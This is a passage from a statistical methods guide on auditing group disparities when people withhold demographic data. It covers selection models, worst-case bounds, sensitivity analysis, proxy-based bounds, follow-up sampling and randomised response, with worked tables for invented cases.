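Some joint models need no group totals. The best known follow the economist James Heckman's 1979 work on selection, which, as Miao and colleagues describe it, combines a model for the missing quantity with a model for whether it is missing, and lets the unrecorded influences on the two be correlated. For a missing attribute, a version with two groups is

person belongs to group B if βX + e > 0

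person discloses if γX + δW + u > 0

The terms e and u stand for everything unrecorded, and the model assumes that they follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation ρ. Among people with the same records, disclosure is unrelated to group if ρ is zero, and members of group B are less likely to disclose than members of group A if ρ is negative. An audit also has to include the outcome in those records or model it in a third equation.

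W is an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of disclosure but is unrelated to the group. A shadow variable, by contrast, is related to the group but not to disclosure. A randomly assigned reminder would be a good instrument because who receives it doesn't depend on the group. The application channel would usually be a bad one, since groups may differ in which channels they use.

Without an instrument, the answer depends on the assumed bell shape. Without X and W, the data contain only two relevant facts, the share of people who disclose and group B's share among them. The model has three unknowns (the disclosure rate, group B's true share and ρ), so every value of ρ fits equally well. Adding X supplies more facts, but they determine ρ only through the exact way group B's share among disclosers changes with the disclosure rate. A different distribution for e and u could fit the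 same data and give a different estimate of group B's true share.

Miao and colleagues note that even if the missing quantity follows a normal distribution and the chance of recording it follows a logistic curve, two different sets of parameter values can sometimes produce the same recorded data, so the data cannot determine which set is correct. An auditor who uses a selection model should therefore name the instrument, and treat a result obtained without one as an illustration of what the distributional assumption implies.

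### Learning withholding rates inside a fair classifier

Machine-learning researchers have tried to estimate each group's withholding rate while training a model to treat the groups fairly. *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few hidden features and learns to rebuild the record from them.

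1. The network predicts each person's outcome and group from their other data.
2. A table of probabilities describes how each true group leads to a recorded value, which may be the right group, the wrong group or a blank. The network learns this table, guided by a prior.
3. The method draws the uncertain groups at random many times (100 in the experiments) from the predicted probabilities, and averages the disparity over the draws.
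4. Training reduces a combination of prediction error, rebuilding error and this average disparity.

The third step avoids treating the most likely group as certain. Because the network could reduce the disparity by changing its predictions of who belongs to which group, Jiang and colleagues let the disparity term influence only the outcome predictions.

The method assumes that withholding depends only on the group, so the rest of a person's data can serve as a large set of shadow variables. It would not suit Case 3, where withholding also depends on the outcome.

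Jiang and colleagues tested the method on US census data, predicting whether people earned over $50,000, and on 50,000 photographs of celebrities, predicting whether annotators had labelled them attractive. They hid a quarter of the outcome labels and hid group membership at a different rate for each group. The method generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than rival methods that also lacked the hidden labels. Its estimates of the withholding rates were less reliable, as the census results show.

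| True withholding rates in the two groups | Estimates, groups defined by sex | Estimates, groups defined by race |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 43% and 86% | 39% and 82% |
| 20% and 40% | 32% and 35% | 30% and 42% |
| 10% and 20% | 11% and 28% | 17% and 25% |

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact withholding rates are hard to recover and emphasise that the estimates fall as less information is hidden. For an audit, the difference between the groups' rates matters more. If two groups of equal size have true withholding rates of 20% and 40%, the second makes up 43% of disclosers instead of 50%. Correcting with the estimates of 32% and 35% raises its share only to 44%, so the correction removes very little of the error.

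The prior may account for some of these results. Without one, the network could swap the two groups' labels and fit the data equally well. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the prior for men averages 50% recorded as male, 10% recorded as female and 40% blank, so it already includes a guess at the withholding rate. The formula they minimise combines the prior's term with an average over people instead of a total, so, unlike in an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the prior's influence does not fade as the dataset grows.

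The prior also matters more when the other data distinguish the groups less clearly. In the earlier example with adverse rates of 10% and 11%, disclosure rates of 80% and 50% fitted almost as well as 96% and 40%, so even a weak prior could decide between them. Photographs reveal sex much more clearly, yet the method still estimated the higher withholding rate in that dataset at 67%, with a reported margin of 2 points, when the true rate was 80%. Jiang and colleagues varied the withholding rates in their experiments but not the prior. An auditor who uses the method should rerun it with several priors and, if the estimated rates change with the prior, report them as assumptions.

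## Bounding the answer when no correction can be defended

Sometimes an auditor cannot defend any assumption about the people who withheld their group, because nobody has asked them why they left the question blank and nothing in the file qualifies as a shadow variable. The auditor can then report *worst-case bounds*, the lowest and highest disparities that the missing answers could produce given the recorded data, instead of a single estimate. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in the 1990s.

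### Worst-case bounds for Case 3

The 3,200 people who withheld their group in Case 3 include 680 who had an adverse decision and 2,520 who did not. Each of them belongs to group A or group B. The disparity is largest if all 680 people with an adverse decision belong to group B and the other 2,520 belong to group A, because that raises group B's adverse decision rate and lowers group A's. The opposite assignment gives the smallest disparity.

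If the auditor knows that group A has 6,000 members and group B has 4,000, then 1,200 of the withholders must be in group A and 2,000 in group B, which rules out the most extreme assignments. The disparities below come from unrounded rates.

| Group totals | Who the withholders are | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Disparity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | A: all 680 adverse. B: all 2,520 others | 1,160 of 5,480 (21.2%) | 240 of 4,520 (5.3%) | −15.9 |
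| Unknown | A: all 2,520 others. B: all 680 adverse | 480 of 7,320 (6.6%) | 920 of 2,680 (34.3%) | 27.8 |
| Known | A: 680 adverse and 520 others. B: 2,000 others | 1,160 of 6,000 (19.3%) | 240 of 4,000 (6.0%) | −13.3 |
| Known | A: 1,200 others. B: 680 adverse and 1,320 others | 480 of 6,000 (8.0%) | 920 of 4,000 (23.0%) | 15.0 |

Both ranges include the true disparity of 10 points, but neither shows which group does worse. The midpoint of a range is not an estimate of the disparity. With known totals, the midpoint is 0.8 points, which is further from the truth than the 2 points measured among disclosers.

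Knowing the totals leaves one unknown, the number of withheld adverse decisions that belong to group B. If that number is x, the disparity in points is

x / 24 − 13.3

The disparity is zero when x is 320, so group B does worse if it accounts for more than 320 of the 680 adverse decisions among withholders. People who know the firm and its customers can discuss whether it does without using any statistics. Group B makes up 62.5% of the withholders, so if the adverse decisions were spread evenly among them, it would account for 425 of the 680 and the disparity would be 4.4 points.

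The next table gives the ranges for all three cases.

| Range of the disparity, in points | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group totals unknown | −10.2 to 30.1 | −13.0 to 27.4 | −15.9 to 27.8 |
| Group totals known | −6.7 to 15.0 | −10.0 to 25.0 | −13.3 to 15.0 |

With known totals, Case 2 has the widest range even though it has the fewest withholders (2,560, against 3,200 in each of the other two). The width depends on how many withholders received adverse decisions, which is 840 in Case 2.

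Random error widens the ranges a little further. In Case 3, with known totals, a 95% margin extends the range by about 1.5 points at the upper end and slightly less at the lower end.

An insurer can know the discrimination-free price exactly without knowing each group's cost. If each adverse outcome is a £1,000 claim, group B's cost in Case 3 could be anything from £60 to £230. But with no rating factors and the correct group shares as weights, the discrimination-free price is £140 under every assignment, because it equals the average claim. With rating factors, the price can vary between assignments, because the fixed weights then differ from the group mix among customers with the same factors. *Identification and Inference on Regressions with Missing Covariate Data* (Aucejo, Bugni and Hotz, 2015) argues that the exact worst-case range is usually too complex to compute for regressions in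 which an explanatory variable is missing.

### Adding one restriction

The ends of the range depend on extreme assumptions about withholders. In Case 3, with known totals, the lower end assumes that 57% of group A's withholders had an adverse decision, compared with 10% of its disclosers, and that none of group B's withholders had one. An auditor may be willing to assume a limit on how far the adverse rates of withholders and disclosers in the same group can differ.

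| Largest difference allowed within a group, in points | Range of the disparity in Case 3, in points |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 | No assignment fits |
| 10 | 5.0 only |
| 15 | 2.5 to 9.2 |
| 20 | 0.0 to 13.3 |
| 30 | −5.0 to 15.0 |
| No limit | −13.3 to 15.0 |

The file rules out the strictest limits on how far withholders' adverse rates can differ from those of disclosers in the same group. If the rates were equal, 360 withholders would have had an adverse decision, but 680 did. The rates must therefore differ by 10 points or more in at least one group.

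A limit that is too strict can also exclude the truth. The adverse rate in group B is actually 28% among withholders and 12% among disclosers, a difference of 16 points, so the 15-point limit gives a range that stops at 9.2 and misses the true value.

The auditor could restrict the direction of the difference instead. Suppose interviews suggest that an adverse decision discourages people in both groups from answering, so that the adverse rate among withholders in each group is at least as high as among disclosers. The range is then −3.3 to 10.0 points. Adding the 20-point limit narrows it to 0 to 10.

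### Sensitivity parameters and reversal values

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation for many values of such a limit, which is then called a *sensitivity parameter*. The *reversal value* is the limit at which the conclusion could begin to fail. In Case 3, the conclusion that group B does worse holds for any limit below 20 points, so the reversal value is 20 points.

Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, proposed a parameter of this kind for missing outcomes. Their k is the largest distance between the distributions of observed and missing outcomes among people with the same characteristics. It ranges from 0, which corresponds to MAR, to 1, which allows any difference. For a yes-or-no outcome, the distance is the difference between two rates, as in the table above. If k is 0.2, at least 80% of the people with missing outcomes resemble those with observed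 outcomes, and the rest could have any outcomes.

They applied the method to US census data in which about a quarter of people had no usable earnings. The finding that education raised earnings more in 1990 than in 1980 was fairly robust, except among the lowest earners. Conclusions about changes between 1990 and 2000 were very sensitive to small departures from MAR.

An auditor may find a reversal value easier to judge when it is expressed as a pair of disclosure rates for each group. For the disparity in Case 3 to be zero, 57% of group A's members with an adverse decision would have to disclose, compared with 84% of its other members. In group B, the figures would be 43% and 51%. An adverse decision would therefore have to discourage disclosure much more in group A than in group B. An auditor with good evidence that group B is more fearful could reject that possibility.

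The same comparison gives a parameter for how strongly disclosure is linked to outcome. In group A, the odds of disclosing would have to be lower by a factor of 3.9 after an adverse decision than after other decisions. The true factors in Case 3 are 1 in group A and 2.9 in group B, so an auditor who allowed factors of up to 3 would correctly conclude that group B does worse.

### Choosing a plausible range

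The best guide to a plausible range is a set of people whose missing answers later became known. Kline and Santos used a 1973 survey whose participants also had earnings on file with the US tax authority. People with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to lack a valid survey answer, and the size of the departure from MAR varied widely between demographic groups. An auditor could make a similar comparison using a branch that later recovered its missing records, although the people in those records may differ from those who refuse outright.

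Outside data can also cap the parameter. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) examines racial disparity in police use of force, where the worry is hidden bias in whom the police encounter. When the analysis allowed the same amount of bias everywhere, the conclusion could fail once the parameter reached 1.33. A more realistic version capped the bias in each area at what its racial makeup made possible, but this raised the threshold only to 1.36.

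The range chosen for the sensitivity parameters can affect the answer more than the data do. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) reanalyses a 1993 survey of 6,136 Edinburgh students, 37.6% of whom declined to say whether they had ever had sexual intercourse. Of those who answered, 73.2% said yes. Over the parameter values in the analysis, the largest bias was about three times the standard error, or roughly 2 percentage points. Worst-case bounds would put the true figure anywhere from 46% to 83%. The 2-point figure is reliable only if the range of parameter values includes the true ones. An auditor should therefore fix the range before calculating the disparity, and publish the reversal value so that readers can apply a different range.

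### Bounds from a proxy and a second dataset

An auditor who has no disclosed subset, or does not trust the one available, can still use a proxy such as surname or address to narrow the range of possible disparities. This does not require assuming that neighbours from different groups fare equally. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, derived the tightest possible range from two datasets. The firm's file holds the outcome and the proxy, and a second file, such as a census, holds the group and the proxy.

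For people with the same proxy value Z, the two files show what share belongs to group B and what share had the outcome, but not how far the two overlap. The overlap, P(A = b, Y = 1 | Z), must lie between

max(0, P(A = b | Z) + P(Y = 1 | Z) − 1) and min(P(A = b | Z), P(Y = 1 | Z))

In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, group B has 30 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 70 of the 100 in the poor one. Suppose the lender refuses 23 people in the rich neighbourhood and 77 in the poor one. In the rich neighbourhood, anywhere from 0 to 23 of those refused could belong to group B. In the poor one, the number is between 47 and 70, because group A has only 30 applicants there and group B has 70. Group B's refusal rate is therefore between 47% and 93%, and the disparity is between −6 and 86 points. Without the neighbourhood data, the disparity could be anywhere from −100 to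 100 points.

If a proxy predicts either the group or the outcome perfectly, the range shrinks to a single value. This happens under the earlier policy of approving everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, because neighbourhood then predicts approval perfectly.

When the second file is a census that describes the firm's customers well, the range does not depend on who disclosed. If an auditor uses the disclosed subset as the second file instead, the range does depend on who disclosed and can exclude the true value.

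Kallus and colleagues tested the method on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, covering White, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. A random sample of 14,903 applications served as the lender's file and the full set as the second file. The proxies were county, income, or both. Every range was wide and contained both the true disparity and zero. Using income as well as county barely narrowed the ranges.

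When income was the only proxy, one extra assumption helped. If the relationship between race and approval changes only gradually with income, White applicants had a higher approval rate than Black applicants or roughly the same one. The size of that gap remained unclear, as did whether White applicants or Asian and Pacific Islander applicants had the higher approval rate.

The ranges were almost certain to contain the truth, because both files came from the same applications and every applicant had a recorded race. The test is more useful for judging how wide the ranges are, but without surnames it cannot show how much BISG would narrow them.

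Stronger proxies gave a clearer result in a second test, on 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The test measured how often an algorithm correctly recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. Genetic markers predict both race and the right dose, and using them as proxies showed that the algorithm did worse for Asian patients than for the others. Adding the patients' other medicines also showed that it did better for Black patients than for the rest. Even then, the direction of the gap between White and Black patients remained unknown.

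### Listing every possibility

In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) calculate a range of possible disparities more directly. Suppose a bank records savings and occupation, and a census records occupation and ethnicity. If each variable has two categories, customers fall into eight groups. Once two of the groups' shares are chosen, the two files determine the other six. The researchers tried 100 values for each of the two free shares, discarded impossible pairs, and calculated the disparity for the rest.

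They repeated this in 25,000 simulated audits, in most of which the two files described slightly or very different populations. The range always contained the true disparity, but its average width was 57 percentage points. The average of the possible values had a mean error of only 0.2 points across all the audits, but the errors had a standard deviation of 15 points. This average is therefore a poor substitute for the range when an auditor has only one audit.

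The method also becomes impractical quickly. With five two-way variables instead of three, there can be 18 free shares and 10³⁶ combinations to try.

### Traffic stops with no recorded race

Kher and colleagues compared how often police searches of Black and white drivers found contraband, and calculated worst-case ranges to account for searches in which officers had not recorded the driver's race. A lower rate for Black drivers suggests that officers search them on weaker grounds.

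In Belmont County, Ohio, the success rate of searches with a recorded race was 6.7 percentage points higher for Black drivers than for white drivers. Assigning the 647 drivers with no recorded race to the two groups in every possible combination gave differences from −9.1 points, with all the unsuccessful searches assigned to Black drivers, to 11.6 points, with all of them assigned to white drivers.

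They did the same for counties in Ohio and for counties or police departments in four other states.

| State | Areas with missing race data | Sign could change | Sign could not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 87 | 71 | 16 |
| Washington | 31 | 6 | 25 |
| Wisconsin | 49 | 5 | 44 |
| Colorado | 32 | 2 | 30 |
| Maryland | 60 | 2 | 58 |

The overall share of missing data was a poor guide to these results. Race was missing for 28% of all stops in Washington's statewide data but only 9% in Ohio's. The test uses only drivers whom officers searched, and 23% of those in Belmont County, Ohio, had no recorded race.

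In Ohio, 66 of the 71 changes would be from a higher rate for Black drivers to a lower one. Kher and colleagues read the results as a sign of more discrimination against Black drivers than the complete records suggest, partly because most of the possible assignments lower the figure. But the number of assignments that lower the figure does not show how likely those assignments are. The results support only the weaker claim that the complete records cannot rule out such discrimination in those counties.

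Kher and colleagues also examined whether race affects a stopped driver's risk of being searched. Knox and colleagues had earlier set limits on this effect that depend on the unknown share of stops that are themselves discriminatory. Those limits assume complete records, and some of the results fell outside them once Kher and colleagues assigned drivers whose race was missing to racial groups. In Ohio, the data still indicated discrimination against Black drivers under the most extreme assignment they tried. A state's records can therefore be too incomplete for one test but complete enough for another.

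### Several flaws at once

An audit may have flaws other than missing data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents a general tool for analysing several flaws together. The auditor draws a causal graph of each flaw and sets a limit on its size. A computer then searches for the lowest and highest values of a fairness measure across all the causal models that fit the data and the limits.

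They studied three flaws:

- The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the real one, as when a firm uses performance reviews to measure the quality of employees.
- Part of the population may be missing from the data.
- The firm's other policies may affect the outcome, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default.

All 14 of the benchmark datasets they examined had at least one of these flaws, and about 60% had all three.

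One test used a model trained on US census data to have equal error rates across groups. With up to 5% of outcomes wrong and 5% of the population missing, the possible difference in error rates reached its maximum. Across the 14 datasets, the difference in outcome rates was the most robust measure, and the difference in how often positive predictions are correct was the least robust.

Error rates are fragile partly because they can depend on very few people. If only 3% of the people in an insurer's file are members of group B who made a claim, missing people who amount to 5% of the population could outnumber them.

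These results overstate the problem for an auditor with withheld answers, because the missing people in Fawkes and colleagues' analysis have no records at all. Their advice to start with as few assumptions as possible and then add others still applies, because it lets the auditor see which assumption produces the result. When they reanalysed data on reoffending, removing one arrow from the graph reduced the range for one error rate to a single value.

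### When a wide range is still useful

Some researchers doubt that wide ranges help anyone make a decision. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring fairness on a recruitment platform, using data that job applicants volunteer. It recommends bounds and sensitivity analysis when applicants' choice to disclose an attribute depends on the attribute itself, but warns that the bounds may be too wide to act on. The platform's staff wanted thresholds that would trigger an alert, and they cannot decide whether to raise one when the range straddles the threshold. Kline and Santos call worst-case bounds "overly conservative" for most applied problems, because such bounds allow patterns of missing data that most researchers would consider implausible.

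Kallus and colleagues argue that a wide range is a warning against drawing conclusions from poor data, and that any single figure is spurious when the data do not identify the disparity. Horowitz and Manski, whom Kline and Santos quote, defend conservative analysis because it shows what researchers with different beliefs can agree on.

The critics are right that the worst-case range in Case 3 cannot show which group does worse. But that does not make a single corrected figure any more trustworthy, and the range can still answer other questions. For example, US employment regulators treat a ratio of favourable rates below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. When the group totals in Case 3 are known, the ratio of group B's favourable rate to group A's lies between 0.84 and 1.17, so neither group's rate can be less than 0.8 times the other's, whoever the withholders are. Without the totals,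 the ratio could be as low as 0.70, so the range would not settle whether it falls below 0.8.

A range can also be enough to show that a model fails a fairness test. Ramineni and colleagues tested a model that predicted income from marital status and capital gains, using census data split into two files. Every possible ratio between the sexes was below 0.8, so the model failed regardless of the missing link between the files.

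Suppose a lender has promised to show its regulator that no group's refusal rate is more than 5 points above another's. In Case 3 the gap could be as large as 15 points, so the lender cannot give that assurance. If it knows the group totals, it could calculate the exact disparity by learning the groups of only the 680 withholders who were refused, rather than all 3,200.

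## Collecting better data and reporting what is missing

An auditor can replace an assumption about the people who withheld their group with data from some of them, and a modest random sample can be enough.

### Following up a random sample

Where the law allows the question, the auditor takes a random sample of the people who withheld the characteristic and works hard to get their answers, for example by telephone or through an independent interviewer. Because the sample is random, it represents everyone who withheld, whatever their reasons.

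The figures below come from Case 3, which is invented. The auditor samples 400 of the 3,200 withholders. On average, the sample contains 150 members of group A and 250 of group B. Each sampled person represents eight withholders, so the auditor multiplies the counts by eight and adds the results to the counts from the original answers.

| | Disclosed at first | In the sample | Sample × 8 | Total |
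|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: people | 4,800 | 150 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Group A: adverse decisions | 480 | 15 | 120 | 600 |
| Group B: people | 2,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Group B: adverse decisions | 240 | 70 | 560 | 800 |

The adverse rates are 10% and 20%, so the disparity matches the true 10 points. A real sample would differ by chance, with a 95% margin of about 2.8 points. The auditor can reduce that margin because the file shows every withholder's outcome. Sampling 200 of the 680 people with an adverse decision, each weighted by 3.4, and 200 of the 2,520 others, each weighted by 12.6, cuts the margin to about 1.5 points.

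Some people will refuse again. Suppose 80% of group A's members in the original sample answer, but in group B only 40% of those who received an adverse decision and 70% of the others answer. The auditor then has 274 answers and 126 refusals.

| Treatment of the 126 refusals | Disparity, in points (truly 10.0) |
|---|---|
| Give all 274 answers the same larger weight | 4.9 |
| Weight answers separately by outcome | 7.6 |
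| Worst-case range, group totals unknown | −3.3 to 14.0 |
| Worst-case range, group totals known | 1.0 to 11.0 |

With known totals, the worst-case range was −13.3 to 15.0 points before the follow-up and is now entirely above zero. Ignoring sampling error, the auditor can conclude that group B does worse, even though almost a third of the sample refused twice.

The first row shows why auditors should not treat a partly successful follow-up as a complete one. J-PAL, a research centre that publishes survey guidelines, used to advise raising response in a subsample and giving it more weight to reduce bias. It changed its advice in response to *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021), which studied a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. Official records gave the earnings and employment of everyone invited, including non-participants. People drawn in by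 higher rewards differed from non-participants even more than the other participants did, so a higher response rate made the survey less accurate.

### Encouraging disclosure at random

A firm can also randomly vary how it words the question, when it asks it, or what reward it offers for answering. The customers who receive each version then have the same group mix and outcomes, apart from chance. If the measured rates differ between versions by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from who chose to disclose, provided that the version did not change people's outcomes or answers.

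Suppose the firm in Case 3 gives half its customers the standard form and the other half a form with a reward. Each half contains 3,000 members of group A, of whom 300 received an adverse decision, and 2,000 members of group B, of whom 400 did. The reward raises disclosure to 90% in group A. In group B, it raises disclosure to 60% after an adverse decision and 75% after other decisions.

| | Standard form | Form with reward |
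|---|---|---|
| Group A: disclosers | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| Group A: adverse decisions among them | 240 (10.0%) | 270 (10.0%) |
| Group B: disclosers | 1,000 | 1,440 |
| Group B: adverse decisions among them | 120 (12.0%) | 240 (16.7%) |
| Disparity, in points | 2.0 | 6.7 |

Group B's measured rate rises by 4.7 points, much more than chance would usually produce. The auditor therefore knows that disclosure in group B depends on the outcome. The table also gives the adverse rate among the people whom the reward persuaded. In halves of equal size, it is

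extra adverse decisions among disclosers ÷ extra disclosers

For group B this is (240 − 120) / (1,440 − 1,000), or 27%.

The formula gives no rate for the 560 members of group B who withhold even when offered the reward, but if the firm knows the group totals, it can use group A's results to estimate one. Group A's rate is 10% on both forms, which supports the assumption that its withholders resemble its disclosers. On the second form, 300 members of group A withheld, so about 30 of them had an adverse decision. The file contains 190 adverse decisions among all withholders on that form, which leaves about 160 for group B. Group B's overall rate is then (240 + 160) / 2,000, or 20%, which matches the true rate.

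Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, prove a general version of the formula in which each further request for an answer acts as the encouragement. It requires four main conditions:

- The timing of requests is unrelated to what people would answer and to their willingness to answer.
- A request does not change the answer itself.
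- An extra request never puts off someone who would otherwise have answered, and a person's willingness does not change with time alone.
- Each request brings in some new answers.

People's answers must also be accurate on average. The firm does not need to randomise its reminders if these conditions hold, and randomising the number of reminders does not make the method valid if willingness or answers drift over time. An estimate for people who never answer still needs a further assumption, or must be given as a range.

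Harris and colleagues tried the method on a survey of career plans at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Among students who responded, men were 20 percentage points more likely than women to intend to become entrepreneurs. The corrected gap was 18 points, but the evidence of selection was not statistically significant, and nobody knows the true gap. They also tested the method on artificial data built to match the published results of the Norwegian survey. The method's 95% intervals contained the true average for five of six variables.

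### What changes people's willingness to answer

Randomly encouraging some people to disclose is useful only if it changes how many do, and mild encouragement often does not. In a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (2021), job applicants saw different introductory statements designed to counter negative attitudes to disclosure. None significantly changed disclosure of sexual orientation or any other characteristic. Applicants may not have read the statements, or disclosure may already have been too high to rise much.

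*Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a voting survey that randomised four features: an advance postcard, the length of the title, the position of the political questions and whether a prepaid reward was visible. Together they had no clear effect on response (p = 0.418), so the researchers based their correction on records of repeated contact attempts instead.

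Rewards and reminders have had clearer effects. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of academic researchers, 1.9% of people responded when they received no reward offer or reminders, and about 4.5% responded when they received a reward offer and two reminders. The Norwegian survey offered some people a chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% with no reward, about 47.5% with a 1% or 5% chance of winning, and about 51.7% with a 7% or 10% chance. These results measure participation in whole surveys, and a reward may work differently when someone has filled in a form and left only ethnicity blank.

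In a pilot, New York's health insurance marketplace explained its race and ethnicity questions more fully, trained the staff who help applicants and did not accept blank answers, although applicants still did not have to state their race or ethnicity. Response rates rose by 20 percentage points for race and 8 for ethnicity, according to *New York State of Health Pilot Yields Increased Race and Ethnicity Question Response Rates* (Planalp, 2021). Because the pilot combined several changes, it is unclear which of them worked.

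Rewards and reminders can also attract different kinds of people. Dutz and colleagues distinguish *active* non-participants, who saw the invitation and declined, from *passive* ones, who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. Existing corrections gave ranges that were either wide or far from the truth, while a model that separated the two groups came closer. This is another reason to record refusals and skipped questions under separate codes, and to randomise rewards and reminders independently.

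Wording can affect what people say as well as whether they answer. In *Estimating the Effect of Asking About Citizenship on the U.S. Census*, Baum, Dietrich and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 9,035 people. Asking about citizenship led people, especially Hispanic respondents, to skip more questions. It also made people less likely to report Hispanic members of their household. A firm that added such a question to one version of its form could not use that version as an encouragement, because the question would also change the groups recorded. But in another randomised experiment, *Impact of Demographic Survey Questions on Response Rate and Measurement*, Ziegenfuss, Easterday and colleagues (2021) found little error in reported race and ethnicity under either condition.

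### Randomised response

People may answer more willingly if no single answer reveals their group. In 1965, Warner proposed a method for this called randomised response. In one version, each customer privately rolls a ten-sided die. Those who roll 1 to 8 report their true group, and those who roll 9 or 10 report the other group. The firm never sees the die, so it cannot tell which answers are true, but it knows that about 80% are.

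Let π be the probability of a true report, q the true share of group B and s the share reported as group B. With two groups,

s = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

and solving for q gives

q = (s − (1 − π)) / (2π − 1)

The formula fails when π is 0.5, because the reports are then pure chance. The next table applies the formula to the 10,000 people in the invented cases, assuming that all of them take part and that π is 0.8. The auditor applies the correction separately to people with and without an adverse decision.

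| | Truth | As reported, on average | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: people | 6,000 | 5,600 | 6,000 |
| Group A: adverse decisions | 600 | 640 | 600 |
| Group B: people | 4,000 | 4,400 | 4,000 |
| Group B: adverse decisions | 800 | 760 | 800 |
| Disparity, in points | 10.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |

The noise gives each person some protection, since only 73% of those reported as group B belong to it. It also makes the estimated disparity less precise. Even if all 10,000 people take part, the noise alone gives the estimate a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. The margin would be 1.1 points if 90% of reports were true and 3.3 points if 70% were.

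The correction removes noise that the firm added at a known rate, but it cannot replace the answers of people who refuse to take part. If only the 6,800 disclosers in Case 3 rolled the die, the corrected disparity would be 2 points, the same as if they had answered openly. Randomised response therefore helps with withholding only if it persuades people who would otherwise withhold to answer. Those people must also follow the rules. If some members of group B distrust the die and always report group A, the noise rate in the formula will be wrong.

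### Pricing with noisy attributes

Zhang and colleagues use randomised response to estimate discrimination-free prices without giving the insurer anyone's true group.

1. The insurer sends each customer's rating factors and claims to a trusted third party, which holds the noisy group reports. The insurer may first transform the rating factors, for instance with a neural network.
2. The third party fits a separate cost model for each group, corrected for the noise.
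3. It averages the group costs with fixed weights and returns the prices to the insurer.

Each customer's record contributes to both cost models. With two groups, its weight is

π / (2π − 1) in the model for the reported group

−(1 − π) / (2π − 1) in the model for the other group

When π is 0.8, the weights are 4/3 and −1/3. The negative weight subtracts the people whom the noise put in the wrong group. In the table above, 760 × 4/3 − 640 × 1/3 gives 800, the true number of adverse decisions in group B. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, fitting with these corrections is equivalent to fitting with the true groups.

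Without the correction, the estimated group costs move towards each other. If each adverse outcome is a £1,000 claim, the estimates would be £114 and £173 instead of £100 and £200. If the model includes rating factors, the supposedly discrimination-free price would also move towards the unawareness price, which brings back part of the proxy effect.

The third party may not know the noise rate, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from an *anchor point*, a combination of rating factors for which the true group is certain. If every student at a college is a woman and 80% of its students appear in the data as women, π must be 0.8. Their method predicts the reported group from the rating factors and takes the highest predicted probability as π. If no combination of factors makes the group certain, the estimate will be too low even if the predictions are perfect. For example, if π is 0.8 and the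 highest chance of being a woman for any combination in the portfolio is 90%, the estimate would be 0.74.

Underestimating π causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same amount, because the correction divides by 2π − 1. In the invented example, where π is 0.8, assuming 0.75 gives a disparity of 12.2 points and assuming 0.85 gives 8.5.

Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their experiments. On 5,000 simulated policies, the estimated group costs became slightly less accurate when π fell from 0.9 to 0.8, but much less accurate when it fell to 0.7. They then added noise to the recorded sex of 1,338 people in a US health insurance dataset. Their estimates of π were too low at all three noise levels, which hurt the results most when the true π was 0.7. Transforming the rating factors with a neural network trained on health spending reduced this effect.

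In these tests, every customer had a noisy report, and the noise was unrelated to rating factors and claims. The results show how well the method removes deliberate noise, but not how it performs when some customers refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise could also come from mistakes in self-reported or inferred data, but those mistakes may be related to price, as Xin and colleagues found for inferred race.

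### What an audit should state

An auditor who cannot recover the missing answers can still help readers judge their effect by publishing the number of people with no recorded group, along with their outcomes. If the auditor in Case 3 published only the results for disclosers and the number of withholders, 3,200, the disparity could be anywhere from −34 to 56 points. Adding that 680 of the withholders had an adverse decision narrows the range to between −15.9 and 27.8 points and requires no new data.

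The auditor should also state why they think people withheld the characteristic, and how the result would change if the reasons were different. For Case 3, with reliable group totals, the statement could contain these entries.

| Item | Entry for Case 3 |
|---|---|
| People with no recorded group | 3,200 of 10,000, with a count for each reason the field is blank |
| Disclosure rate by outcome | 51.4% after an adverse decision, 70.7% after others |
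| Disparity among disclosers | 2.0 points |
| Assumed mechanism | An adverse decision discourages disclosure in group B but not in group A, with the evidence for this |
| Disparity under that assumption | 10.0 points |
| Disparity if data are MAR | 2.5 points |
| Disparity if an adverse decision changes the odds of disclosing equally in both groups | 5.4 points |
| Worst-case range | −13.3 to 15.0 points |

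A reader who rejects the auditor's explanation can then see how much the audit's results depend on it. The audit should also give the source of the group totals and any sensitivity parameters.

The audit by Selvaraj and colleagues meets part of this standard by reporting how few cases had a documented race. But it does not give the system's error rate for the cases without one, which the company could calculate. The error rate was about 6% in the 6,505 cases with a recorded sex and about 7% in those with a documented race. Chance could explain a gap this small, but readers would have learned more from a direct comparison of cases with and without a documented race.

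### New York City's rule on unknown groups

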